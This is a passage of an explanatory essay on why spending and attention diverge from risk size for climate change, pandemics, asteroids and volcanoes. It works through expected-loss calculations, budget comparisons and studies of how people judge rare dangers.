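# Why public attention and funding diverge from the size of a risk: climate change, pandemics, asteroids and volcanoes

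## What it means for attention to diverge from risk

A magnitude 7 volcanic eruption would affect the climate much as the impact of a one-kilometre-wide asteroid would, by putting enough material into the upper atmosphere to dim sunlight worldwide, cool the surface and damage harvests. The last magnitude 7 eruption, at Tambora in Indonesia in 1815, killed an estimated 100,000 people nearby and lowered the average global temperature by about one degree; crop failures, famine and epidemics followed. According to *Huge volcanic eruptions* (Cassidy and Mani, *Nature*, 2022), an eruption of this size is hundreds of times more likely over the next century than an asteroid or comet collision, yet work on asteroids receives hundreds of millions of dollars a year, while preparation for large eruptions has no comparable funding or coordination.

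Climate change, pandemics, asteroids and volcanoes could all harm people on every continent, but the effort societies put into each one matches neither its likelihood nor the number of people it could kill. This mismatch is not necessarily a mistake, because some risks are easier to reduce than others. Astronomers can find an asteroid decades before it arrives, and a spacecraft can push it off course, but nobody yet knows how to stop an eruption. A dollar might therefore do more good against asteroids, even though eruptions are more likely. Judging whether a mismatch is a mistake requires some definitions and a rule for how much effort a risk warrants.

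### Risk and expected loss

A global catastrophic risk is the possibility of an event that would seriously harm people across the world. The U.S. Code has contained a similar definition since 2022. Its examples include severe pandemics, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden and severe changes to the climate, nuclear war and emerging technologies. The extreme case is human extinction, which the statute classes separately as an existential risk. "Supervolcano" usually refers to a super-eruption of magnitude 8 or more, which is about ten times larger than Tambora and far rarer. The comparison with asteroids above is for magnitude 7 eruptions.

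The usual measure of a risk's size is its expected loss, the probability of the event multiplied by the harm it would do. Akbari and MacKenzie (2025), in *Optimizing Resource Allocation to Mitigate the Risk of Disruptive Events*, calculated it for sixteen hazards in Iowa. They gave a disease outbreak on the scale of COVID-19 a probability of just under 1 per cent a year, with about 8,400 deaths and 500,000 injuries or hospitalisations. They valued a death at $11.6 million and an injury or hospitalisation at a tenth of that. The harm comes to about $680 billion, so the expected loss is roughly $6.7 billion a year. A severe flood is far more likely, at 45 per cent a year, but its expected loss, using the same values, is only about $210 million a year. Most of the disease figure comes from injuries and hospitalisations, so assigning them a lower value would reduce it considerably.

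Besides prices, the number depends on whose losses are counted, a choice that matters most for extinction. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the text of a lecture at the University of Tasmania, adds up human welfare year by year and multiplies each year by a survival term that equals 1 while humanity exists and 0 afterwards. Extinction therefore sets every later year to zero, whereas an ordinary disaster lowers welfare for a time. The weight of those later years depends on the discount rate, the percentage by which the calculation marks down each further year. At 5 per cent, one life today outweighs eight billion lives five hundred years from now, which the lecture treats as a reason not to discount lives in that way. The probability may also be uncertain, sometimes too uncertain for any figure to have a firm basis.

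### Kinds of attention

"Attention" loosely covers at least five things. Public concern is how much people worry about a danger, news coverage is how much journalists report on it, and research is the work scientists do on it. Public budgets are what governments spend on it, and private investment is what firms, households and donors spend. Salience is how readily a danger comes to mind for the public, journalists or officials. It is distinct from these five but influences them all.

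Attention and funding can diverge from each other. When Cassidy and Mani wrote, volcanologists had been asking for a dedicated monitoring satellite for more than twenty years without getting one. According to an October 2026 *Nature* study, a large eruption within five years could do more than $3 trillion of damage. An Italian web portal covered the study, and the news aggregator Zazoom picked up the story as *Caos climatico con la prossima grande eruzione vulcanica non siamo pronti* (2026). Neither the study nor the coverage commits any government to spending. Private investment can be even less connected to concern, since a company that builds a wind farm for profit adds to climate investment whether or not its owners worry about the climate.

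A claim that one hazard overshadows another therefore needs to specify the kind of attention. Maruichi, Biukoto and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Geohazards Must Be Part of the Pacific’s Resilience Agenda* that climate change has dominated global discussion of disaster risk in the Pacific, while geological hazards, which they consider just as consequential, get less recognition. Their opinion article calls for more investment, but the imbalance they describe is in discussion, and budgets may not show it to the same extent.

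The total budget for a hazard can be misleading, because the money may pay for preparedness, which prevents or limits a disaster, or for relief, which goes to victims and rebuilding afterwards. A country can spend heavily on relief and do little to prevent the next disaster. Akbari and MacKenzie report that the main US fund for immediate disaster response committed between $37 billion and $79 billion a year from 2020 to 2024.

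Neglectedness is how little effort a problem receives, relative either to its size or to the effort that would be useful. A very large danger that nobody can do anything about can be neglected by the first definition but not by the second, because no effort would be useful.

### How much effort a risk warrants

Economists allocate spending by marginal return, the reduction in expected loss that the next unit of money or effort would bring. Under this rule, a hazard with ten times the expected loss does not necessarily get ten times the money. Suppose that another million dollars would prevent more loss if spent on pandemics than on asteroids. Moving a million from asteroids to pandemics would then lower the total loss at no extra cost. The most effective measures are usually funded first, so the return on pandemic spending falls as money is added, and the return on asteroid spending rises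 as money is taken away. The transfers stop being worthwhile when the last dollar spent on each hazard reduces expected loss by the same amount.

Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, state the rule in symbols. Let *m* be the money spent on averting event *i*, and let C(*m*) be the probability of the event at that level of spending. More money lowers C, but by less and less. If U₀ is the value of a world without the event and Uᵢ the value of a world with it, the best division of a fixed budget satisfies

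C′ᵢ(mᵢ)(Uᵢ − U₀) = λ for every event *i*.

The first factor is the change in probability that one more dollar brings, and the second is the harm. Their product is the marginal return, and λ is the same for all events. The equation holds for hazards that receive some money. A hazard may rightly receive none if its first dollar would return less than λ.

The projects most worth funding do not always address the largest risk, as a study of Iowa shows. Akbari and MacKenzie took 52 projects from the state's emergency plan and looked for the best set at each budget. The first $1 million lowered total expected loss from $7.6 billion to $5.0 billion, and the second lowered it only to $4.6 billion. Beyond about $30 million, each extra dollar reduced expected loss by less than a dollar. Disease accounts for almost nine-tenths of the expected loss before any spending, yet the one project they selected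 at every budget costs $24,000 and protects sewage works from floods.

Only four of the projects address disease, and they are general ones, such as training and awareness campaigns, that apply to all sixteen hazards. They must still account for most of the improvement, because the first million dollars of spending saved $2.6 billion, while the other fifteen hazards together have an expected loss of only $0.9 billion. Their estimated effect is also the weakest part of the calculation, because Akbari and MacKenzie converted the state's letter grades into percentages themselves and assumed that a top-graded general project cuts the harm from every hazard, including a pandemic, by a tenth. When they tried other percentages, much the same projects ranked highest, but the size of the savings is far less certain.

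### Two worked cases

The best amount to spend on a hazard grows with its risk, at a rate that depends on how quickly the returns to spending diminish. Let R be the hazard's expected loss before any spending, and *x* the money spent on it.

In the first case, each doubling of spending removes the same share of the original risk for every hazard. Going from $1 million to $2 million removes as large a share as going from $100 million to $200 million. The marginal return is proportional to R/x, so it is equal across hazards only when x is proportional to R. A hazard with 100 times the expected loss should therefore get 100 times the money, as one might first assume. If the two budgets are $100 million and $1 million, an extra $10,000 is a hundred times smaller as a percentage of the larger budget, but it works on a risk a hundred times as large, so it reduces expected loss by the same amount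 in both places.

Cotton-Barratt's *Areas of endeavour* gives a reason to expect this pattern in a field made up of many separate problems, where difficulty ranges from trivial to enormous and hard problems are no more valuable than easy ones. If people solve the easiest problems first, and there are about as many between difficulty 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100, the second batch costs ten times as much as the first and does the same amount of good. The pattern fails near the beginning and end of a field. Doubling a vaccine budget from $1 million to $2 million achieves almost nothing if the task is to supply billions of people, and near the end, no amount of money can remove more than the whole risk.

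For the second case, suppose that spending reduces the expected loss to R/(1 + x/c), where *c* is a constant, the same for every hazard. It is the sum that halves the risk: spending *c* leaves a half, 2*c* a third, 3*c* a quarter. The marginal return is now R/[c(1 + x/c)²]. Setting this equal to λ and rearranging gives

1 + x/c = √(R/(cλ)),

so 1 + x/c grows with the square root of the risk. If one hazard has 100 times the expected loss of another, its value of 1 + x/c should be ten times as large. With *c* at $10 million, the best division is as follows.

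| Total budget | Larger risk | Smaller risk | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $90 million | $90 million | nothing | – |
| $200 million | $190 million | $10 million | 19 to 1 |
| $1,190 million | $1,090 million | $100 million | 10.9 to 1 |
| $11,090 million | $10,090 million | $1,000 million | 10.1 to 1 |

The smaller risk should get nothing until the larger has received $90 million. After that, the ratio of spending on the larger risk to spending on the smaller falls towards 10 to 1, rather than 100 to 1. If a government with $1,190 million to spend divided it in proportion to risk, the expected loss would be about 30 per cent higher than under the best division.

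The formula is a simple version of one from the economics of computer security, which also addresses how much to spend in total. *Investing in Cybersecurity* explains that spending should stop when the expected benefit of another dollar equals its cost. For two broad classes of formula, that point is never above about 37 per cent of the expected loss, and for the formula used here it is never above 25 per cent, however large the risk.

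One formula covers both cases. If the marginal return is proportional to R divided by *x* to the power η, the best spending is proportional to R to the power 1/η. Setting η at 1 gives the first case, and setting it at 2 gives the second once budgets are large. Values below 1 give the largest risks more than a proportional share of the money. According to *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy assumes the first case by default, but in 2021 it used an η of 0.375 for the charity evaluator GiveWell. At that value, a risk twice as large should get more than six times the money. The 0.375 comes from charitable giving and may not apply to disasters. For most global catastrophes, the right value is a guess.

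Officials often have to act without knowing how much their spending will reduce a risk. In *Estimating Terrorism Risk*, Willis, Morral and colleagues (2005) advised the US Department of Homeland Security that until it knew how well its measures worked, dividing money in proportion to risk was "the next best approach". They reasoned that places at higher risk probably offer more and larger opportunities to reduce it. On this view, proportional spending is a stopgap, and a departure from it is weak evidence of a mistake.

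### Limits of the rule

The equation treats each event as if it had its own budget. *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, a forum post about the later, published version of Alexandrie and Eden's paper, objects that real spending does not divide up this way. A dollar spent on pandemic preparedness makes a mild epidemic, a catastrophic pandemic and an extinction-level one all less likely, so it makes more sense to compare whole hazards or particular projects than single outcomes. The arithmetic also changes when there are several extinction risks and the aim is for humanity to survive them all, because the chances of surviving each one are multiplied together. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) studies this problem.

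People can also disagree about what the money is for. Suppose that policymakers count only people now alive and follow the rule perfectly. Alexandrie and Eden show that a donor who also counts future generations would still find some causes better to fund than others. For that donor, the return on averting an event depends on the share of all present and future lives that would be lost, divided by the share of present lives that would be lost. The donor can therefore see a mismatch in funding that fits the risks by the policymakers' measure.

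People can also disagree about fairness when the expected loss is the same. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (2026) describes a planner who can either protect two of three buildings completely or give each of the three a two-thirds chance of survival. Two buildings survive on average either way, but a planner who wants to spread risk evenly will prefer the second policy. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* argues more generally that comparing risks is indispensable for exposing inconsistencies, but that no agreed set of principles settles policy in every case.

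### From a hazard to a budget

In practice nobody applies the rule to all hazards at once. When US senators introduced the bill that led to the 2022 definitions, Breaking Defense reported that agencies handled threats separately, with different priorities, resources and degrees of urgency, and that the government had never assessed the risks together. Congress then required an assessment. The Department of Homeland Security published the first one in 2024, and Pielke describes it in *Global Existential Risks*.

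Funding a hazard takes more steps than drawing attention to it. People judge the danger by what they have experienced and heard, and journalists influence what people hear by choosing what to report. Voters may reward politicians for acting on the hazard, or politicians may only believe that they will. An institution responsible for the hazard can then ask for funds, but without such an institution, nobody has the job of asking. Nathan and Hyams (2021), in *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, use a similar division into individual, organisational and societal factors. They interviewed sixteen people involved in governing artificial intelligence and biotechnology, several of whom thought governments would not act until a disaster of some size had happened. Funding also sustains attention, because an agency with a budget produces findings that journalists report, which keeps the hazard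 in people's minds when the next budget is due.

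## Likelihood and spending for four hazards

Nobody tracks spending on climate change, pandemics, asteroids and volcanoes on a common basis. The best climate total covers the whole world and includes private investment, while the clearest figures for the other three are items in the US federal budget. The table lists this spending alongside the chance of each event happening anywhere in the world.

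| Hazard | Probability | Likely harm | Annual spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Already happening; about 2.8°C of warming by 2100 under current policies | About 250,000 extra deaths a year from 2030 to 2050, from four causes only | $2.0 trillion worldwide (2024), including $1.2 trillion of private money |
| Pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 or worse | 1 to 3 per cent a year | 15 million deaths or more | $2.8 billion for US vaccines, drugs and stockpiles (2024) |
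| Impact of an asteroid 1 km wide or more | 1 in 7,000 per century on average; about 1 in 120,000 for the next century | Worldwide cooling and crop failures | $297 million for US planetary defence (2024) |
| Magnitude 7 eruption | About 1 in 6 per century (1 in 10 to 1 in 5) | At Tambora, 100,000 deaths nearby, then famine | $37.5 million for US volcano work on eruptions of every size (2026) |
| Super-eruption | About 1 in 170 per century (1 in 480 to 1 in 50) | Very uncertain; about ten times the size of Tambora | Same programme |

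### How likely each event is

Large eruptions throw sulphur into the upper atmosphere, and some of it falls on the polar ice sheets, forming layers that researchers can date and count. Mani used such counts to estimate a one in six chance of a magnitude 7 eruption in the next hundred years, according to the University of Cambridge, or about one eruption every 600 years. *Anticipating future Volcanic Explosivity Index (VEI) 7 eruptions* (Newhall, Self and Robock, 2018) reviewed historical and geological evidence instead and estimated one or two per thousand years. The rough agreement is reassuring because the two methods have different weaknesses. A medium-sized eruption rich in sulphur can leave as much in the ice as a giant one, while geologists miss eruptions whose deposits have eroded or lie under the sea.

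Super-eruptions are so rare that estimates of their frequency depend heavily on how researchers correct for gaps in the record. Rougier, Sparks and colleagues (2018) used a statistical model to make that correction in *The global magnitude-frequency relationship for large explosive volcanic eruptions*. They estimated one super-eruption every 17,000 years, with a 95 per cent interval from 5,200 to 48,000 years.

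Astronomers estimate how often asteroids hit Earth by combining telescope counts of near-Earth objects with calculations of how often their orbits lead to a collision, and they check the result against craters. The US National Research Council (2010) gave these average intervals between impacts in *Defending Planet Earth*.

| Diameter | Average interval between impacts | Chance per century | Area at risk |
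|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 2,000 years | 1 in 20 | A city or district |
| 140 m | 30,000 years | 1 in 300 | A region |
| 300 m | 100,000 years | 1 in 1,000 | A continent |
| 1 km | 700,000 years | 1 in 7,000 | Possibly the whole world |
| 10 km | 100 million years | 1 in 1 million | The whole world, with mass extinction |

These are long-run averages, and for the largest asteroids they overstate the danger in the coming century. Astronomers have already found about 95 per cent of those between 1 and 10 kilometres wide, and none of these is on course to hit Earth in that time, so the remaining risk comes from the undiscovered ones. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) therefore puts the chance of an impact by an asteroid this size at 1 in 120,000 in the next century, down from 1 in 6,000 in an average century. Volcanologists cannot make a similar adjustment, because no survey can show that a volcano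 will not erupt for a hundred years.

Estimates of pandemic risk come from past outbreaks or simulated ones. In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) fitted a statistical distribution to four centuries of epidemics and put the chance of one with an impact like that of COVID-19 at about 2 per cent a year. The Center for Global Development, a research institute in Washington, used computer simulations of outbreaks and published estimates of 2.5 to 3.3 per cent a year. Akbari and MacKenzie's figure for Iowa is lower, at just under 1 per cent. Even at 1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one such pandemic in a century is 63 per cent, and at 3.3 per cent it is 97 per cent. The World Health Organization estimated that COVID-19 caused 14.9 million deaths in 2020 and 2021, including indirect ones, and more people died in the pandemic after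 that.

Climate change does not fit this format, because warming has already begun and the uncertainty is about how far it will go. The UN Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that current policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming by the end of the century, though the actual figure could be well above or below that. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, considers it very likely that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet by between 2 and 5°C. The figure of 250,000 deaths a year is a World Health Organization estimate of the deaths climate change will cause through malnutrition, malaria, diarrhoea and heat stress around the middle of the century, before temperatures are at their highest. It leaves out deaths from storms, floods and conflict.

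### What the spending figures count

*Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2026* (Abraham, de Aragão Fernandes et al., 2026), published by the research organisation Climate Policy Initiative, tracked $2.008 trillion of climate finance in 2024 and gives a preliminary estimate of $2.06 trillion for 2025. More than $1.2 trillion of the 2024 total was private. Banks and other commercial lenders and investors supplied $572 billion and companies $327 billion, both for profit. Households spent another $332 billion, mostly on electric cars, solar panels and better home insulation or heating.

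Private investment in energy and transport makes up between 38 and 61 per cent of all climate finance. Energy received $954 billion and transport $497 billion, but these sums include public money, and Abraham and colleagues give no private total for the two sectors together. Private investment in cutting emissions came to $1.23 trillion across all sectors, which is the most that energy and transport can have received from private sources. Other sectors received $463 billion for cutting emissions, from public and private sources combined. Even if all of that was private, about $770 billion of private money must have gone to energy and transport.

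Most of this spending gives the buyers benefits besides a safer climate. A solar farm sells electricity, and rooftop panels lower a household's bills. Battery electric cars account for nearly 80 per cent of the transport figure, and many of their buyers would otherwise have bought a petrol car. Because the $2 trillion includes much low-carbon equipment that people would want anyway, it is a poor measure of how much they are willing to give up to reduce the risk.

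Grants come closer to that, since the giver does not get the money back, and they totaled $134 billion in 2024. Adaptation, which protects people from the warming that does occur, received $64 billion. The overall total excludes guarantees and insurance, and Abraham and colleagues are still extending its coverage of power grids and urban railways. Climate change has by far the largest budget of the four hazards, but it falls far short of the average of $7.8 trillion a year that they estimate would be needed from 2025 to 2030 to keep warming to 1.5°C.

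There is no comparable worldwide total for pandemic spending, because the same laboratories, clinics and health workers also deal with ordinary disease. A narrow American figure is easier to defend. For 2024, Congress gave $1,015 million to the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority, which pays companies to develop vaccines, drugs and tests. It gave $825 million to Project BioShield, which buys such products before they have a commercial market, and $980 million to the Strategic National Stockpile. These three amounts total $2.8 billion.

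This figure is too high in one respect, because all three programmes also prepare for anthrax, chemical weapons and nuclear attacks. But it omits basic research at the National Institutes of Health, disease surveillance by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, state health departments, hospitals, vaccine makers' own investment and spending by every other country. The World Health Organization and the World Bank estimated in 2022 that adequate preparedness would cost about $31 billion a year and that international funding was at least $10.5 billion short. These are estimates of need and don't show how much is actually spent.

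The asteroid figure is more precise but varies sharply from year to year. NASA's *FY 2026 President's Budget Request Summary* lists $296.7 million for planetary defence in 2024. Of this, $255.7 million was for one space telescope, NEO Surveyor, which will search for asteroids in infrared light, leaving $41.0 million for everything else. NASA requested $304.2 million for 2026 and projected $346.3 million for 2027. The projection falls to $81.0 million for 2028, after the telescope's launch.

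Congress may change these amounts. The House Appropriations Committee's bill for 2027 includes $283.7 million for the telescope to keep its launch on schedule, according to Villafranca's *FY2027 Appropriations Update* (2026) for the American Geophysical Union. The administration's 2027 request also funds the telescope, but The Planetary Society's *The FY 2027 NASA budget request* notes that the request omits the amounts for earlier years, which makes changes harder to follow. NASA's budget line excludes European and Chinese missions and general-purpose observatories that find asteroids during other work.

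Scientists in the US Volcano Hazards Program monitor about 170 potentially active volcanoes from five observatories, work out which areas an eruption would endanger, and issue warnings. The program had $37.5 million in both 2025 and 2026. For 2027 the administration requested $29.5 million, according to the U.S. Geological Survey's *Budget Justifications and Performance Information Fiscal Year 2027*. The request would cut about $6.0 million from hazard assessments and $2.0 million from the National Volcano Early Warning System, a plan to give the most threatening volcanoes the best instruments. These figures exclude supplemental funding.

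By early December 2026, Congress had not settled the amount for 2027. The House committee's bill would give all of the Geological Survey's natural hazards work $186.0 million, compared with $200.1 million in 2026 and the administration's request of $136.5 million. Villafranca's second *FY2027 Appropriations Update* (2026) lists no separate sum for volcanoes. Earthquakes would get $95 million and landslides $13.5 million, leaving about $78 million for volcanoes, coastal hazards, magnetic storms and the global network of seismographs, compared with $91 million in 2026. The volcano programme could therefore lose money under the House bill too, though probably less than the administration proposed.

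A stopgap law keeps the government open in the meantime. Both chambers' versions held the Geological Survey and its sister agencies at 2026 funding levels, with exceptions such as for wildfires (Congressional Research Service, *Interior, Environment, and Related Agencies*, 2026). The House accepted the Senate's version on 1 September (Smith, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*, 2026). The law expires on 11 December, but a senator on the appropriations committee expects another extension, until February or March (Trapnell, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, 2026).

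For now, $37.5 million a year is the right figure, because the lower one is only a proposal. Congress did not make most of the cuts proposed the previous year. It gave the USGS $528.8 million more for 2026 than the administration had requested, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Geological Survey (USGS)* (2026).

### Asteroids and volcanoes compared

Cassidy and Mani base their case for volcano funding on the contrast with asteroids. According to Eos' *People Need to Think Bigger About Volcanic Catastrophes*, their examples of asteroid spending included a $300 million NASA mission launched in 2021. That mission, the Double Asteroid Redirection Test, steered a spacecraft into a small asteroid to change its orbit.

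How much likelier large eruptions are than impacts depends on the size of the asteroid. With the National Research Council's intervals, a magnitude 7 eruption is about 3 times as likely as the impact of a 50-metre asteroid, 50 times as likely as a 140-metre one, and 170 times as likely as a 300-metre one. For the 1-kilometre asteroid that Mani considers comparable in its effect on the climate, the figure is nearly 1,200. Their phrase "hundreds of times more likely" therefore overstates the ratio for small asteroids and understates it for the most relevant ones. The ratio also depends on the size of the eruption. A super-eruption, which is how ScienceAlert described the likelier event, is only about 40 times as likely as the impact of a 1-kilometre asteroid.

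Combining likelihood with budgets gives a rough measure of how unevenly the United States treats the two hazards. Divide the annual spending on each by its probability per century:

- Asteroids of 1 kilometre: $300 million for a chance of 0.014 per cent, or $21 billion a year for each percentage point.
- Magnitude 7 eruptions: $37.5 million for a chance of 16.7 per cent, or $2.25 million a year for each percentage point.

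The first is about 9,300 times the second, because the asteroid budget is 8 times as large and the eruption is nearly 1,200 times as likely. The likelihood ratio stays the same as long as the comparison is between these two events, but the budget ratio changes with almost every decision about what to include.

| What the budgets include | Asteroids | Volcanoes | Ratio of budgets | Ratio per unit of probability |
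|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline figures | $300m | $37.5m | 8.0 | 9,300 |
| Average asteroid budget, 2026–2030 | $178m | $37.5m | 4.7 | 5,500 |
| Asteroid budget after launch, 2028 | $81m | $37.5m | 2.2 | 2,500 |
| No telescope | $41m | $37.5m | 1.1 | 1,300 |
| One shared radar satellite added to volcanoes | $300m | $110m | 2.7 | 3,200 |
| A tenth of NASA's Earth science added to volcanoes | $300m | $251m | 1.2 | 1,400 |
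| A tenth of the volcano programme | $300m | $3.75m | 80 | 93,000 |

The telescope affects the asteroid spending figure most. NASA is paying for it over a few years, but the orbits it measures will remain useful for decades, so spending in a single year near the peak of construction overstates the normal level. Averaging over 2026 to 2030 is a reasonable compromise. Without the telescope, NASA's planetary defence work costs about as much as the volcano programme.

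Satellite spending poses the opposite problem because it covers much more than volcanoes. NISAR, a radar satellite that NASA built with India's space agency, measures small movements of the ground, including the swelling of volcanoes as magma rises. NASA gave it $72.1 million in 2024, but it also measures glaciers, earthquakes and forests. Volcanologists use several other Earth-observing satellites, and no budget shows what share of the satellites' cost to assign to eruptions, so the tenth in the table is only an illustration. NASA's whole Earth science budget was $2.1 billion in 2024, so even a modest share exceeds the entire budget of the Volcano Hazards Program.

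Discounting routine monitoring, by contrast, raises the ratio. Most of the $37.5 million goes to watching American volcanoes for eruptions far smaller than Tambora, to protect nearby towns and air traffic. The same instruments would help to detect a magnitude 7 eruption in the United States, but they would not provide food stores or a plan for a year of poor harvests. If, as an illustration, only a tenth of the programme counts as preparation for a global catastrophe, the ratio rises to 93,000.

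Asteroid searches protect everyone, wherever an asteroid might fall, whereas the Volcano Hazards Program monitors only volcanoes in the United States and its territories, about an eighth of the world's 1,350 or so potentially active volcanoes. If they also account for an eighth of the risk, which is a crude assumption, the chance of a magnitude 7 eruption at one of them is about 2 per cent per century. The headline ratio then falls from 9,300 to about 1,200. A full comparison would include spending by Indonesia, Japan, Italy and other countries, but nobody has published a worldwide total for volcanoes.

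The headline ratio depends most on which asteroids are counted. Astronomers have already found most of the 1-kilometre asteroids, so NASA is building NEO Surveyor to find objects of 140 metres and more. At 140 metres, the ratio is 400 instead of 9,300, but the harms are no longer comparable, because an asteroid of that size would devastate a region without cooling the whole planet. Using Ord's figure for undiscovered asteroids raises the ratio to 160,000, which is also misleading. The remaining risk is small partly because past searches succeeded, so dividing by it makes a more successful programme look more wasteful.

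### Which comparisons hold

The claim that the United States spends more on asteroids than on volcanoes is weak. It holds for the main budget lines, but it depends on spending for a telescope that NASA will soon finish paying for. Counting an eighth of NASA's Earth science budget as volcano spending is also enough to reverse it.

The claim that it spends more on asteroids in proportion to their probability is much stronger. Even if the asteroid budget excludes the telescope and the volcano budget includes all of NASA's Earth science, a deliberately absurd concession, spending per unit of probability is 22 times higher for a 1-kilometre asteroid than for a magnitude 7 eruption. Also counting only American volcanoes lowers the multiple to about 3. The exact multiple means very little, but spending per unit of probability remains higher for the asteroid after all of these changes. For 140-metre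 asteroids, however, the same two budget concessions make it roughly equal to that for the eruption.

Expected loss also depends on how many people each event would kill, which is much less certain than its probability. At the headline budgets, the two hazards would receive the same money per expected death if the asteroid impact killed 9,300 times as many people as the volcanic eruption. If a magnitude 7 eruption killed 100,000 people, as Tambora did in its surroundings, the impact would have to kill 930 million, which is conceivable for a global catastrophe. If the eruption also caused a famine and killed a million, the impact would have to kill more people than are alive. The argument that volcanoes are underfunded relative to their expected loss therefore depends on Mani's judgement that the two events would do similar damage to the climate, and on how many people would starve as a result.

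Estimates of extinction risk also rank volcanoes above asteroids, but by a smaller margin. Cassidy and Mani, in *The Risk of Huge Volcanic Eruptions*, cite Ord and others as estimating that volcanoes pose 100 times the existential risk of asteroids and comets combined. With an asteroid budget 8 times as large, spending per unit of risk would be 800 times higher for asteroids than for volcanoes. Cassidy and Mani also set out to challenge some of the assumptions behind such estimates, so this figure is even less certain than the others.

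In the University of Birmingham's announcement, Mani called the underinvestment in large eruptions "simply reckless". The ratios alone cannot support that conclusion, because they do not measure how much benefit additional spending would bring in either budget.

Pandemics have a larger expected toll than asteroids or volcanoes unless the death tolls above are far too low. At 1 to 3.3 per cent a year and 15 million deaths, pandemics kill an average of between 150,000 and 500,000 people a year. A magnitude 7 eruption would have to kill about 90 million people for such eruptions to average even 150,000 deaths a year. American spending on vaccines, drugs and stockpiles is 75 times the volcano budget and more than 9 times the asteroid budget, so funding does match the risk to some extent. Whether pandemics get more or less money per expected death than eruptions depends on how many people the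 famine after an eruption would kill.

Climate change receives the most money on any reasonable count, but the size of its lead depends on what counts as climate finance. The World Health Organization and the World Bank recommended spending $31 billion a year on pandemics. Even that full amount would be less than a quarter of the grants that climate projects received, and less than 2 per cent of total climate finance. Most of the gap between the $31 billion and total climate finance is money from investors and car buyers, who expect something in return.

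## Why people discount disasters they have not lived through

In the 1970s, a group of American students estimated that tornadoes killed 688 people a year in the United States, when the true figure was about 90. Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues collected this and many similar estimates in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978) and found that people generally overestimated rare causes of death. This seems to contradict a common explanation for weak preparation against huge eruptions, that people ignore rare catastrophes.

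Tornadoes and huge eruptions are rare in different ways. A tornado is very unlikely to kill any particular American, but tornadoes kill some Americans every year, and newspapers report the deaths. No magnitude 7 eruption has happened anywhere since 1815.

### Estimating causes of death

The tornado estimate comes from an experiment with 41 causes of death. Lichtenstein and colleagues told 39 students that traffic accidents killed 50,000 people a year and asked them to estimate annual deaths from the other 40 causes. Their answers covered far too narrow a range. The students estimated that botulism killed 379 people a year, when it killed 2, and that heart disease killed 25,900, when it killed 738,000. In general, they overestimated causes that killed fewer than about 800 people a year and underestimated the rest.

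The students may have started from the number they were given and adjusted it too little, which would make their estimates too high for rare causes and too low for common ones. Another 31 students, who were told instead that electrocution killed 1,000 people a year, gave lower estimates for 34 of the 41 causes. The high estimates for rare causes therefore don't necessarily mean that those dangers frightened the students.

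Some errors went beyond this general pattern, with especially high estimates for floods and tornadoes and low ones for asthma, diabetes and lightning. Lichtenstein and colleagues attributed these errors partly to the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples can be remembered or imagined. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman had described it in 1973. A tornado is striking and kills several people at once, whereas people with diabetes die one at a time and rarely make the news. Knowing about the problem hardly helped. When the researchers showed new students the earlier wrong answers and explained the likely causes, the students improved on 54 per cent of those answers, compared with 52 per cent for students who got no explanation.

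The list left out unfamiliar causes of death and those whose toll varied greatly from year to year, so it excluded hazards like huge eruptions, which kill nobody for centuries and then perhaps millions. The closest cause on the list was smallpox, which had killed nobody in the United States since 1949. The students who had heard the traffic figure still estimated that smallpox killed 88 people a year. People may thus overestimate even a danger that has disappeared if someone asks them about it by name, though usually nobody does.

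Later studies cast doubt on the role of vivid events. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, reanalysed the 1978 data together with similar data from Germany and Switzerland. The media overreported dramatic causes of death in all three countries, but only the American students overestimated those causes relative to undramatic ones. In the combined data, the evidence favoured no difference between the two kinds of cause by about seven to one. Deaths among people's friends and acquaintances predicted their estimates, while media coverage did not. Pachur compared how people ranked the causes, so the result does not address the narrow range of their numerical estimates. It suggests that people rely more on what happens to those around them than the 1978 study implied. Nobody today knows a victim of a magnitude 7 eruption, so people cannot judge that risk in this way.

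### Learning from description and from experience

People can learn about a risk by reading its probability or by living with it, and the two can lead to opposite choices. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues showed this in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), a study of 100 students at the Technion in Israel. Half the students read a description of each gamble, including the probabilities. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons on a screen, and each click showed one outcome drawn at random from that button's gamble. They could click as often as they liked before choosing one gamble to play for money, at two cents a point. Each student faced three of the six problems below.

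| Option with the better average | Alternative | Chose the better average from description | Chose it from experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of 4 points | 3 points for certain | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of 4 | 25% chance of 3 | 64% | 44% |
| Lose 3 for certain | 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
| Lose 3 for certain | 80% chance of losing 4 | 28% | 56% |
| 10% chance of 32 | 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
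| 2.5% chance of 32 | 25% chance of 3 | 64% | 12% |

The third problem resembles insurance because a small certain loss protects against a large unlikely one. Most students who read the probabilities took the certain loss, while most who learned by clicking took the gamble. In all six problems, students who read the probabilities gave the rare outcome more weight than those who clicked. The difference was small enough to be due to chance only in the second problem.

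The main reason is that students clicked only about 15 times per problem, or roughly seven times per button. With so few draws, a rare outcome usually turns up less often than its probability implies, and often not at all. In the insurance-like problem, 12 of the 25 students who clicked saw the large loss less often than expected, and all 12 chose to risk that loss. Only six of the other 13 did. Recent draws also seemed to matter more than earlier ones. The average results from the second half of a student's clicks predicted 75 per cent of final choices, compared with 59 per cent for the first half.

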